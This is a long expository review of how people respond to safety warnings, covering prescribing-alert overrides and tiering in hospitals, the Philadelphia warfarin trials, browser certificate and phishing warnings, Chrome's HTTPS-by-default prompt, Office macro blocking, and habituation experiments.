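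Many overrides were justified. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 36.5% and 39% of the alerts to be false positives. In the Boston primary care study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. A doctor can reasonably override an alert that is correct about an interaction, for instance if the patient has no good alternative and the doctor can watch for side effects. In the New York study, however, doctors overrode 48% of the alerts that correctly identified a wrong dose for a patient with kidney disease.

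Harm after an override was uncommon. In three studies, adverse events, such as drug reactions, followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these studies also examined whether heeding the alert would have helped. One found no preventable events, and the other, in Boston primary care, found them after 0.8% of overrides. Doctors in the Boston practices overrode roughly 3,200 alerts in three months, so if the 0.8% rate held for all of them, about 25 preventable events would have followed.

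Van der Sijs and colleagues interpreted these findings using the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents. A doctor who dismisses an important alert unread commits what Reason calls an active failure. Frequent false alarms make this failure more likely, as does a doctor's belief that the pharmacy will catch any mistake. The reviewers therefore recommended changing the system first, by removing inappropriate alerts and sending some of the rest to nurses or pharmacists. They also noted that a doctor can make a mistake by heeding an alert and cancelling a drug that the patient needs.

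### What doctors did after giving a reason

Many soft stops ask for a reason, on the theory that a doctor who has to justify an override will think again. Van der Sijs and colleagues favoured the practice, partly because the reasons would inform pharmacists. But the reasons doctors entered were often of little use. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a summary of a 2007 study, reports that 53% of prescribers offered no clinical justification, even though more than 70% of the overrides involved critical interactions.

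Choosing a reason from a list does not show that the doctor read the alert. In the Partners clinics, one frequent soft stop concerned tramadol, a painkiller, and cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant. Doctors overrode it 27 times with the reason "Will adjust dose as recommended". When Paterno reproduced the alert with a simulated patient, it did not recommend a dose. Some doctors may have meant that they would choose a lower dose themselves, but others may have clicked the first plausible reason.

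Slight and colleagues checked patients' records to see what doctors did after overriding an alert. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates at Partners practices between 2009 and 2011. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, then looked for evidence that the reason given was true.

| Reason for an appropriate override | Overrides | Supported by the record |
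|---|---|---|
| The patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 81% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 35 | 60% |
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 36% |

When doctors overrode alerts, their statements about the past were mostly accurate, but they did not keep most of their promises to monitor the patient. The software recorded these promises but could not ensure that anyone kept them. An override that was safe only with a later blood test could therefore become unsafe because nobody ordered the test. These doctors were the most frequent overriders, so others may have done better.

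### Sorting alerts by severity

Van der Sijs's *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* describes an attempt at Erasmus to remove the alerts that doctors overrode most often. The researchers asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 such alerts. Switching them off for the whole hospital was problematic because departments differed in how they monitored patients and physicians differed in what they knew about the drugs, so an alert that is redundant for a heart specialist may tell a surgeon something new.

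Tiering is a compromise in which a hospital keeps mild alerts but stops them from interrupting, and reserves the strongest response for the most dangerous drug combinations. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. In an earlier proposal for the study, Paterno identified them as Massachusetts General, which had tiered alerts like those in the clinics, and Brigham and Women's, which did not. At the Brigham, every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them by typing a reason.

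The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts logged from February 2004 to February 2005, 31,876 from the tiered hospital and 39,474 from the other. They counted an alert as accepted if the doctor removed one of the interacting drugs.

| Severity of the interaction | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% (hard stop) | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

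The hard stop guarantees the 100%, whatever doctors thought of the alerts. The 34% is more informative because it indicates how much the block changed. Without the block, doctors went ahead in about two-thirds of cases with combinations that the network's own committee thought no patient should receive. Some of those doctors may have been right, and Paterno suggested examining such overrides to see whether any of the interactions belonged at the moderate level.

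Even without tiers, doctors at the Brigham accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones. All the alerts interrupted doctors in the same way and were equally easy to override, but their text differed, including the recommended action. The doctors must therefore have been reading some of the alerts or recognising the dangerous drug pairs from memory.

Doctors accepted 29% of moderate alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. The hard stop did not guarantee this difference, because doctors at both hospitals could override moderate alerts. The most likely explanation is that doctors at the tiered hospital were interrupted less often and so paid more attention to each interruption. Conference slides on the study, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attribute the gap to less alert fatigue from fewer interruptions. At the Partners clinics, 77%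 of interaction alerts were passive, meaning they did not interrupt the doctor. With the same mix of alerts, a hospital without tiers would have interrupted doctors more than four times as often for the same orders.

Severity labels are a less convincing explanation. When van der Sijs and colleagues added severity levels to the alert text at Erasmus, doctors overrode more alerts. The tiered system also doesn't seem to have gained compliance by making overrides harder. According to Paterno, doctors with tiered alerts could pick a reason for an override from a list, while those at the Brigham had to type one.

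A comparison of two hospitals cannot show that tiering caused the gap, however. The hospitals may also have differed in their patients, training or attitude to software, any of which could affect how doctors respond. The large number of alerts does not solve this problem, because they all came from the same two hospitals. The reported p-value, below 0.001, makes it very unlikely that the gap came from chance variation in which alerts appeared that year, but it does not rule out these other causes. It would have helped to know how doctors at Massachusetts General responded before tiering began. Wright, Aaron and colleagues later made before-and-after comparisons of this kind, when a hospital changed its software, in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*.

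Tiering also added a hard stop, removed most interruptions and distinguished the levels from each other, all at the same time. The hard stop might have made doctors more likely to heed the moderate alerts, by leading them to take the system seriously. To separate these effects, a hospital would need to introduce the changes one at a time.

### Two trials in Philadelphia

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began two trials involving warfarin in August 2006. They randomised clinicians within the same two hospitals, which avoided the problem of comparing one hospital with another. Strom told HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that he wanted to test a commercial product because most of the earlier studies that showed benefits came from institutions that had written their own software.

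The first trial tested alerts about prescribing warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, compared a soft stop with the passive alert that came with the software. The second trial, on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, compared the near hard stop described earlier with the hospitals' usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

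| | Warfarin and a painkiller | Warfarin and an antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Soft stop | Near hard stop |
| Comparison group | Passive alert | Phone call from a pharmacist |
| Clinicians randomised | 1,963 | 1,981 |
| End of trial | December 2007 | February 2007, stopped early |
| Desired responses, new alert | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57%) |
| Desired responses, comparison group | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |

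Requiring a response to the painkiller alert had no measurable effect. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the soft stop as without it (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The true effect could therefore have been anything from a modest benefit, with desired responses rising from 28% to perhaps 36%, to considerable harm. An improvement as large as the one in the antibiotic trial is well outside that range.

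Both trials counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert (within ten minutes, in the antibiotic trial). This is easy to extract from a computer log, but it only roughly indicates whether the clinician made a good decision. A doctor who phoned the pharmacist, explained why the patient needed both drugs and reordered within five minutes would count as a failure, while one who gave up in irritation or, in the antibiotic trial, reordered after fifteen minutes would count as a success.

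Because of the ten-minute limit, the comparison group's 13.5% may also understate what phone calls achieved over a whole day. If a pharmacist called half an hour after the order and persuaded the doctor to cancel it, the cancellation would not have counted.

Randomising clinicians rather than patients creates another uncertainty, because hospital patients usually have several clinicians. A doctor blocked by the alert could have asked a colleague in the comparison group to place the order. The log would then have recorded a desired response from the first doctor, even though the patient received both drugs. But this would have to have happened very often to explain a difference of 44 percentage points.

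### An extra click and an outside check

The trials suggest that an extra click and an outside check are different kinds of intervention, rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same one. With the soft stop, the doctor who had decided to prescribe both drugs also decided whether to override the alert. A doctor who was confident, mistaken or in a hurry when prescribing would usually still be so when the alert appeared. The near hard stop brought in a second person, or at least made the doctor find a reason the software would accept.

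Both groups of the antibiotic trial involved a pharmacist, however. In the comparison group, the pharmacist telephoned the doctor after the doctor had placed the order. If the doctor did nothing, the patient could receive both drugs. In the alert group, the order could not go through until the doctor telephoned the pharmacist. The presence of an expert who could object was therefore not enough to produce the higher figure, and the groups differed in whether the order depended on the conversation.

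The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from the pharmacist's judgment and how much from the nuisance of making the call. The distinction matters because nuisance deters busy doctors even when their reasons are good, and its effect would fade if they found a faster way around the call.

The different drug pairs also complicate the comparison. Strom called warfarin with this antibiotic "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Doctors who shared that view would have been more willing to accept an alert about the antibiotic than one about a painkiller, regardless of how the alerts were designed.

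Paterno's figures from the Boston clinics give some idea of how much the drugs mattered. Doctors there accepted 110 of 260 soft-stop alerts (42%) for warfarin with the same antibiotic, compared with 25% for the painkiller soft stop in Philadelphia and 57% for the near hard stop there. The clinics treated outpatients and measured acceptance differently, so the numbers are only loosely comparable, but part of the gap between the two Philadelphia alerts probably reflects the drugs. A trial that gave some doctors a soft stop and others a near hard stop for the same pair of drugs would have shown how much of the gap came from the type of stop. Later studies came closer to that design.

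### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board ended the antibiotic trial early, after six months, because the block also stopped orders that patients needed. Four patients in the alert group waited for treatment, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. A patient who goes without needed warfarin may develop a clot, and an untreated infection can worsen quickly. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but the board judged the risk too high.

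The main outcome measure could not have detected these treatment delays. If a doctor did not reorder a drug within ten minutes, the log would have recorded a desired response, even if the patient then waited three days for the drug. The researchers found the delays only because they were also monitoring patients for harm.

The ethics board had insisted on that monitoring out of concern for the comparison group. It at first objected to the trial because the near hard stop seemed so certain to work that withholding it from those patients would be unethical. Strom pointed out to HealthExec that the board was in effect calling the hospitals' usual care unethical. The board let the trial proceed on condition that it would end early if patients were being hurt. The patients at risk turned out to be those whose doctors had the new alert.

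If doctors in the alert group had responded like those in the comparison group, roughly 26 of their 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, instead of 111. The near hard stop therefore produced about 85 extra desired responses and four known delays, or about one delay for every 21 extra responses. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the trial's main measure was orders, not bleeding. A hospital could accept this ratio for a drug combination that is nearly always fatal, but it would be hard to justify for one that doctors can often manage with blood tests.

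The hospitals abandoned the near hard stop, as AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) records. By the time the results appeared in 2010, pharmacists were again phoning about orders for both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, and some, such as patients with HIV, had good reason to.

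## Browser and document security warnings, 2006 to 2026

One of the two Philadelphia trials was based on about 1,000 alerts and the other on 342. Web browsers show millions of security warnings a month. Since 2013, researchers at browser companies have published counts of how people respond to them and run experiments on randomly chosen users. Unlike doctors and train drivers, most of these users have no training in the danger, and nobody supervises them.

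Browsers mainly warn about phishing sites, malware sites (which try to install harmful software) and certificate errors. A certificate error means the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the site the user asked for, so someone on the network may be intercepting the connection. The browser can respond with an icon or label (a passive alert), a full-page warning that the user can click through (a soft stop), or an error page with no way through (a hard stop).

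### A shopping study with fake emails

Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2, both released in 2006, interrupted people who opened a known phishing page. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested these warnings on 60 people from the Pittsburgh area who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Each person used their own credit card to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent an email that appeared to come from the same shop. It threatened to cancel the order unless the buyer followed a link, which led to a copy of the shop's login page. The timing made the emails convincing, and all but two people followed at least one link.

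The researchers formed the groups according to the browser that people already used. The control group had older browsers that showed no warning.

| Group | People | Followed a link | Entered login details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interruptive warning | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interruptive warning | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive warning | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| No warning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

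Egelman and colleagues report that 79% of the people who saw an interruptive warning heeded it, although the counts in the table give 30 of 39, or 77%. Only one of the ten people in the passive-warning group heeded the warning, a small box that could take five seconds to appear and could only be dismissed. Six of the ten missed it at least once because they were already typing and their keystrokes closed it.

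Firefox users may have been more cautious people, since the study did not assign browsers at random. The groups reported similar time online, and the two with interruptive warnings had equal numbers of technical novices. A safer comparison is between the two Internet Explorer groups, where 9 of 19 people gave up their details after an interruptive warning and 9 of 10 after a passive one. Interruption therefore roughly halved the share of people who gave up their details, a smaller effect than one might infer from the 79% figure. With so few people, the difference was only just statistically significant.

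Internet Explorer's interruptive warning resembled the one it showed for certificate errors, which people often met on sites they trusted. Half of the Internet Explorer group thought they had seen the warning before, compared with 20% of the Firefox group, and people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. One participant reasoned that since the browser still let people continue, "it couldn't be that bad". People may take the option to continue as evidence that continuing is fairly safe, which can weaken a soft stop's message.

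People could also be protected without understanding the danger. Of those who heeded a warning, 32% still believed that the emails were real and that they would lose their orders. Two participants closed the Internet Explorer warning unread, clicked the link again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding that the site was broken. Closing the warning kept them off the page, whereas clicking the X in the corner of Firefox's warning took users to the site.

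### Twenty-five million warnings in ordinary use

Laboratory studies can exaggerate how readily people ignore warnings. In one study of certificate warnings, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by counting responses during ordinary browsing by Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The table gives the clickthrough (override) rates.

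| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The study's summary gives a range of 9% to 23% for malware and phishing, which leaves out Firefox's lower malware figure. Firefox's certificate figure is the least certain because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing pre-release versions.

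All six warnings filled the page until the user acted, so interruption cannot explain why one had a clickthrough rate ten times as high as another. General indifference to security cannot explain it either, because most people turned back at five of the six warnings. They heeded those five much more often than doctors heeded most prescribing alerts.

Accuracy explains part of the pattern. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on Google's list of dangerous sites, which had few false entries. Certificate errors, by contrast, often have innocent causes. Felt's talk slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, list several, including a wrong computer clock, a Wi-Fi login page and antivirus software. In both browsers, the warning least likely to indicate real danger also had the highest clickthrough rate.

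Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about untrusted certificate issuers, the most common certificate error, but only 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. Both differences fit the idea that people stop paying attention to a warning they see repeatedly. But a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so some of these users may have been returning to a site they had good reason to trust.

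Expertise did not make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux users have some reason to worry less about malware, but not about giving a password to a fake site. Cranor had predicted that experts would second-guess warnings, sometimes wrongly, and this may be an example.

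### Why Chrome's certificate warning did so much worse

Chrome's clickthrough rate for certificate errors was more than double Firefox's. False alarms cannot easily explain the gap, since users of both browsers visit much the same web. Akhawe and Felt also doubted that the number of clicks mattered much, although Chrome users needed one click to continue and Firefox users needed three. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome users still went through more often. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people make one decision when they see the warning and then carry it out, however many clicks it takes.

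Firefox also by default stopped warning users about a site once they had accepted its certificate, while Chrome warned them on every visit. Suppose someone encounters two sites with certificate errors, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. They would click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) but nine of ten in Chrome (90%). A browser that repeats its warnings can therefore make its users look more reckless even when they behave the same way.

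Hard stops distorted the comparison in a similar way. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate errors on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Such blocks made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. The clickthrough rates exclude them, so if people are more careful on such sites, Chrome's rate left out the warnings they were most likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers' clickthrough rates. The same distortion could affect a hospital's override rate if the hospital turns its most persuasive alerts into hard stops and measures overrides of the rest.

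The remaining possible explanation was the design of the warning, which Google could test directly. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues copied Firefox's warning into Chrome and showed it to randomly chosen users in August 2013. Other users saw Chrome's own warning, with or without an added picture. The experiment covered 130,754 warnings.

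| Warning shown in Chrome | Clickthrough rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's own | 67.9% |
| With a picture of a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a picture of a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a picture of a traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's | 56.1% |
| Copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy in Google's colours and buttons | 55.8% |

The copy of Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate by 12 points. It lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, where about 15% of Firefox users turned back, and the researchers estimated that adding the box would have lowered the rate by another 8 points. Design therefore explained between a third and a half of the gap. The pictures, meant to make people feel watched, had almost no effect.

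The experiment also supported the doubts about extra clicks. The copy required two clicks, and 98% of people who made the first also made the second. The confirmation box probably deterred more people because it was more complicated, with technical details about the error. A soft stop that requires one more easy click therefore seems to deter very few people who have already decided to go ahead, which is consistent with the failure of the painkiller alert in Philadelphia.

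The highest estimates for design and blocked sites would together account for 35 of the 37 points. But the figure for blocked sites is an upper limit, and neither study measured the effect of Firefox remembering exceptions. Differences between the browsers' users may also have contributed.

### The redesign of 2014

Google then designed a new certificate warning from scratch, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They hoped people would understand it and make an informed choice, but if not, they wanted it at least to steer people to safety. They cut the main text from about 70 words to 17, removed terms such as "certificate", and lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to sixth or seventh grade.

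They also used what they call opinionated design, visual cues that favour one choice. In the old warning, the buttons for leaving and continuing looked equally important. In the new one, the button for leaving was bright blue, and the option to continue was a plain text link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

The researchers tested the text and the layout separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group.

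| Text | Layout | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made a difference of 1.2 points, small enough to be chance. The new layout added 26 points. Chrome 37 adopted the grey version in August 2014, and among ordinary users who shared their data, the proportion who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the improvement was not just due to novelty.

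Better understanding of the danger does not explain why people turned back. In a survey with 7,537 responses, the researchers showed people the text of different browsers' warnings and asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking email. People could answer that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but guessing would have given about 50%. Most people also greatly overestimated how much of their data was at risk, whichever text they saw.

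The result fits poorly with Wogalter's model, in which people understand a warning before they act on it. A person who sees one bright button and no obvious alternative can choose the safe option without going through the model's intermediate steps. The wording may have mattered so little because people responded to half of Chrome's certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds, too little time to read 70 words.

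The experiment did not separate the effects of the blue button and the hidden link, which raise different concerns. The button is a recommendation, but the hidden link blocks anyone who never finds it. Felt and colleagues worried that such people might switch to another browser, so they watched Chrome's help pages for complaints. They found none from users who could not find the link, but had no direct way to count people who gave up or switched. Someone who turns back in one browser and opens the same page in another is recorded as a success in the first browser's log. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019), which describes a later redesign of Firefox's warnings, lists keeping people who meet these errors from switching browsers as one of its goals.

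A higher rate of turning back also does not show better judgment, because Google's data did not distinguish real attacks from innocent errors. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 certificate warnings signal a real attack, and that people cannot tell which. Raising the share who turn back from 37% to 62% then stops another two or three dangerous visits and about 247 harmless ones. Google's researchers accepted the loss of harmless visits because they considered caution safer. They also hoped that losing visitors would push site owners to fix their certificates, which would reduce false alarms for everyone.

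### What people gave as their reasons

By 2018, browser warnings had improved enough that researchers wanted to know why some people still ignored them. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, taken just after they encountered a real warning. This method avoids the artificial setting of a laboratory and can show why people acted as they did, which usage data does not record.

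The survey found many reasons, which depended on the situation. Unlike older work, it did not find a single dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from deciding well. Malkin and Egelman concluded that further progress would require fixing a range of smaller misunderstandings. A single redesign is therefore unlikely to repeat the gain of 2014.

In Egelman's 2008 study, people dismissed Internet Explorer's warning because it looked like others they routinely ignored. The contrast with that finding may reflect better design, since browsers had made serious warnings more distinctive in the meantime. Asking people for their reasons may also hide some habituation, because a person who closes a warning out of habit may not realize it and may give a more acceptable reason. Brain-imaging studies avoid this problem because they do not rely on self-reports.

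### Errors with no way through

Browsers reserve hard stops for cases in which a false alarm is unlikely. A site's owner can use HTTP Strict Transport Security to tell browsers to use only secure connections to the site. If the site's certificate then fails, the browser shows an error page with no link to continue. Chrome also came with a list of such sites and, for some of them, records of the certificates to expect.

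This arrangement gives the decision to someone who knows more than the user. A visitor to a bank's site cannot tell whether a certificate error comes from an attack or a clerical mistake, but the bank knows that it intends to keep its certificates valid. If it commits to that in advance, an error on its site becomes much stronger evidence of an attack. The bank has a reason to keep this commitment, because forgetting to renew a certificate would shut out its own customers. The Philadelphia hospitals had no equivalent, because nobody could certify in advance that a particular patient would never need both drugs.

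Browsers can also block a danger so narrowly that the user has nothing to decide. In 2013, if a well-known site unknowingly loaded an advertisement from a listed malware domain, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox blocked only the advertisement and showed the rest of the page. Akhawe and Felt thought that Chrome users might disbelieve such a warning because they trusted the site. This could help explain why Chrome's malware clickthrough rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed. Firefox had in effect followed the engineers' first preference, which is to remove a hazard instead of warning about it.

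### Chrome's warning for unencrypted sites

HTTP, the web's original protocol, does not encrypt traffic, so others on the network can read or alter it. HTTPS is the encrypted version. For years, Chrome marked HTTP pages with the words "Not Secure" in the address bar, a passive alert. In *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), Google's Chrome team announced that from Chrome 154, in October 2026, the browser would by default ask permission before opening any public site without HTTPS.

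In 2015, a warning about every unencrypted page would have appeared too often for people to tolerate, because only about 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS. That share reached 95% to 99% by about 2020 and then levelled off. Even then, the warning would have interrupted users on roughly one page in 50.

Google reduced the number of warnings in three ways. It exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because their owners cannot easily get a certificate and only someone on the same local network could attack the connection. It contacted companies responsible for many of the remaining HTTP connections and encouraged them to switch. It also made the browser remember a user's permission for each site. According to the Chromium project's guide *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, the permission lasts 15 days and renews with each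 visit, so a regular visitor may see the warning only once.

In a trial of Chrome's warning before insecure HTTP connections among a small percentage of Chrome 141 users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the ninety-fifth percentile fewer than three. Google first turned the warning on for the more than one billion people who use Chrome's enhanced protection. On October 21, 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that it was on by default for everyone.

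They gave three reasons for replacing the label. People often fail to notice it. It cannot appear on an HTTP address that immediately redirects to another page, although an attacker could exploit that brief connection. It also appears only after the browser has connected, when the user's data may already be exposed. This last problem would remain even if everyone read the label, because a warning shown after an action cannot prevent that action.

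Early figures from the full release suggest that the warning is rare. Nearly 95% of desktop users see none in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to Google team figures reported in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). Warnings are even rarer on phones. If warnings were spread evenly among desktop users, each would see one roughly every 20 weeks, but a minority who visit many old sites will see most of them.

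Google has published how often the warning appears, but not how often people click through it or how many attacks it prevents. The low frequency should help, given how people responded to common certificate errors. But almost every HTTP site that triggers the warning will be harmless at the time, so people who see it will usually learn that continuing was fine. Users can also turn the feature off, and employers can exempt particular sites or prevent their staff from changing the setting.

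Google is also using warnings to pressure site owners. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces a plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificates that depend on an issuer's ECDSA P-256 key, starting March 15, 2027. Sites that have not replaced theirs by then will trigger a full-page warning. These warnings will result from a change in Chrome's standards and will seldom mean an attack is under way. If many owners miss the deadline, their visitors will get practice in treating certificate warnings as a formality.

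### Blocking macros in Office files

Microsoft made a similar move from asking to blocking with Office macros, against attackers who could adapt their methods. Macros are small programs inside Word and Excel files that automate tasks such as filling in a report, and criminals have long used them to install malware. For years, Office opened files containing macros with the macros switched off and showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button that ran them in one click.

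Microsoft Office blocked macros by default, so a person who ignored the warning bar stayed protected. Attackers therefore used the document itself to persuade people to click "Enable Content". A typical file showed a blurred page and a notice, often with a Microsoft logo, that the reader had to click the button to see the text. The notice appeared on the same screen as the warning and offered something the reader wanted.

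In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. A red bar replaced the yellow one and offered a link to more information but no button to run the macros. To run them, a user had to save the file, open its properties in Windows and tick a box marked "Unblock". Users could still do this on their own, but no longer by reflex, so the change turned a soft stop into a near hard stop. It also interfered with legitimate work. Microsoft paused the rollout in early July after user complaints and resumed it later that month with clearer instructions.

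Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. By 2023, such attachments had almost disappeared from the attacks it tracked. Most of the first fall came before the block had reached ordinary users, which makes it harder to tell what caused it. Microsoft had announced another restriction, on an older type of Excel macro, in late 2021, and attackers probably began to change their methods once they knew about the planned restrictions. Proofpoint's figures also count attempts, so they do not show how many fewer people were infected.

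Attackers kept using email. Over the same period, Proofpoint saw their use of container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, and of Windows shortcut files rise by nearly 175%. Disk images let attackers get around Office's macro block. Windows marks files from the internet, and Office blocks macros only in files with that mark. A disk image carried the mark, but the files inside it did not, so Office treated them as local. Microsoft fixed this in November 2022.

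Around the same time, criminals turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. They hid a malicious file beneath a picture of a button and told the reader to double-click the button. OneNote showed a warning that the reader could dismiss with a click, much like the old macro bar. In 2023 Microsoft replaced this warning, too, with a block on dangerous file types. Unlike drug interactions, which stay the same when a hospital blocks them, attackers respond to a block by looking for another route that still depends on someone's click.

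## Why repeated warnings stop being read

A person who clicks through a familiar warning may not have taken it in, may have learned that it is usually false, or may have decided that the danger is too small to be worth their time. A browser or hospital log records the same override in each case, but a remedy for one cause can be useless for another. Researchers ran experiments from the 1990s to 2018 that help to tell these causes apart.

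### Five days in a scanner

Habituation in the strict sense involves no decision. The theory is that the brain forms a memory of a stimulus when it first appears and responds less to anything similar that follows. If so, attention should recover during a break, as the memory fades. It should also decline more slowly if the stimulus keeps changing, because each new version matches the memory less well.

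An early brain-imaging study found a large drop in visual processing after the second exposure to a warning, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). That study used a single session, so it could not show the effect of a night's rest. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reports a longer experiment. Fifteen people lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied between showings, with an added symbol, a red background, a wobble or a zoom.

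Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with each repetition. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, and more than half of that drop had happened by the second day. The researchers included some new pictures each day so they could separate habituation from tiredness.

Attention recovered only partly overnight. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer eye fixations on a warning each time it was repeated, or roughly 0.76 fewer over three repeats. By the next morning they had regained about 0.37, around half of the loss. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline within a day by about a third and the decline across days by about a fifth, but it did not improve the overnight recovery.

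These are measures of attention, not safe behaviour. Someone may barely glance at a familiar warning and still obey it, because they recognise it and know what to do. The exposure was also unusual, since few people see 160 warnings in half an hour.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To measure behaviour, Vance and colleagues followed 102 students for three weeks. The students thought they were helping with a study of how people rank apps. Each weekday they installed three apps on their own phones from an unfamiliar app store, which showed the permissions each app requested before the download. The researchers told them to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording sound at any time, and tested them on these rules beforehand. Students who reviewed too many dangerous apps risked losing their course credit.

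On average, the students saw fewer than five permission warnings a weekday, and more than a third of these listed a forbidden permission. At the start, students refused 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. The odds of refusing a dangerous app were also about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings, although this estimate is imprecise.

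The students still remembered which permissions were dangerous and still cared. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 and about the harmless ones at 2.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that the students may have learned the warnings were empty threats because no forbidden app harmed them. But this applied equally to both groups, so it cannot easily explain the final gap of 21 percentage points between them. It could explain some of the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing, as could boredom with a daily chore. The gap is somewhat uncertain because the analysis left out 32 other students who dropped out early.

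The result also counts against the idea that people ignore warnings only because they have weighed the danger against the effort of refusing. A new colour or animation changes neither, yet it had a large effect.

### Alarms that are usually false

People also respond to alarms according to how often past alarms were true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly three in four alarms when three in four were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

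Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching might still appeal as a compromise because it lets people ignore some false alarms without abandoning the system.

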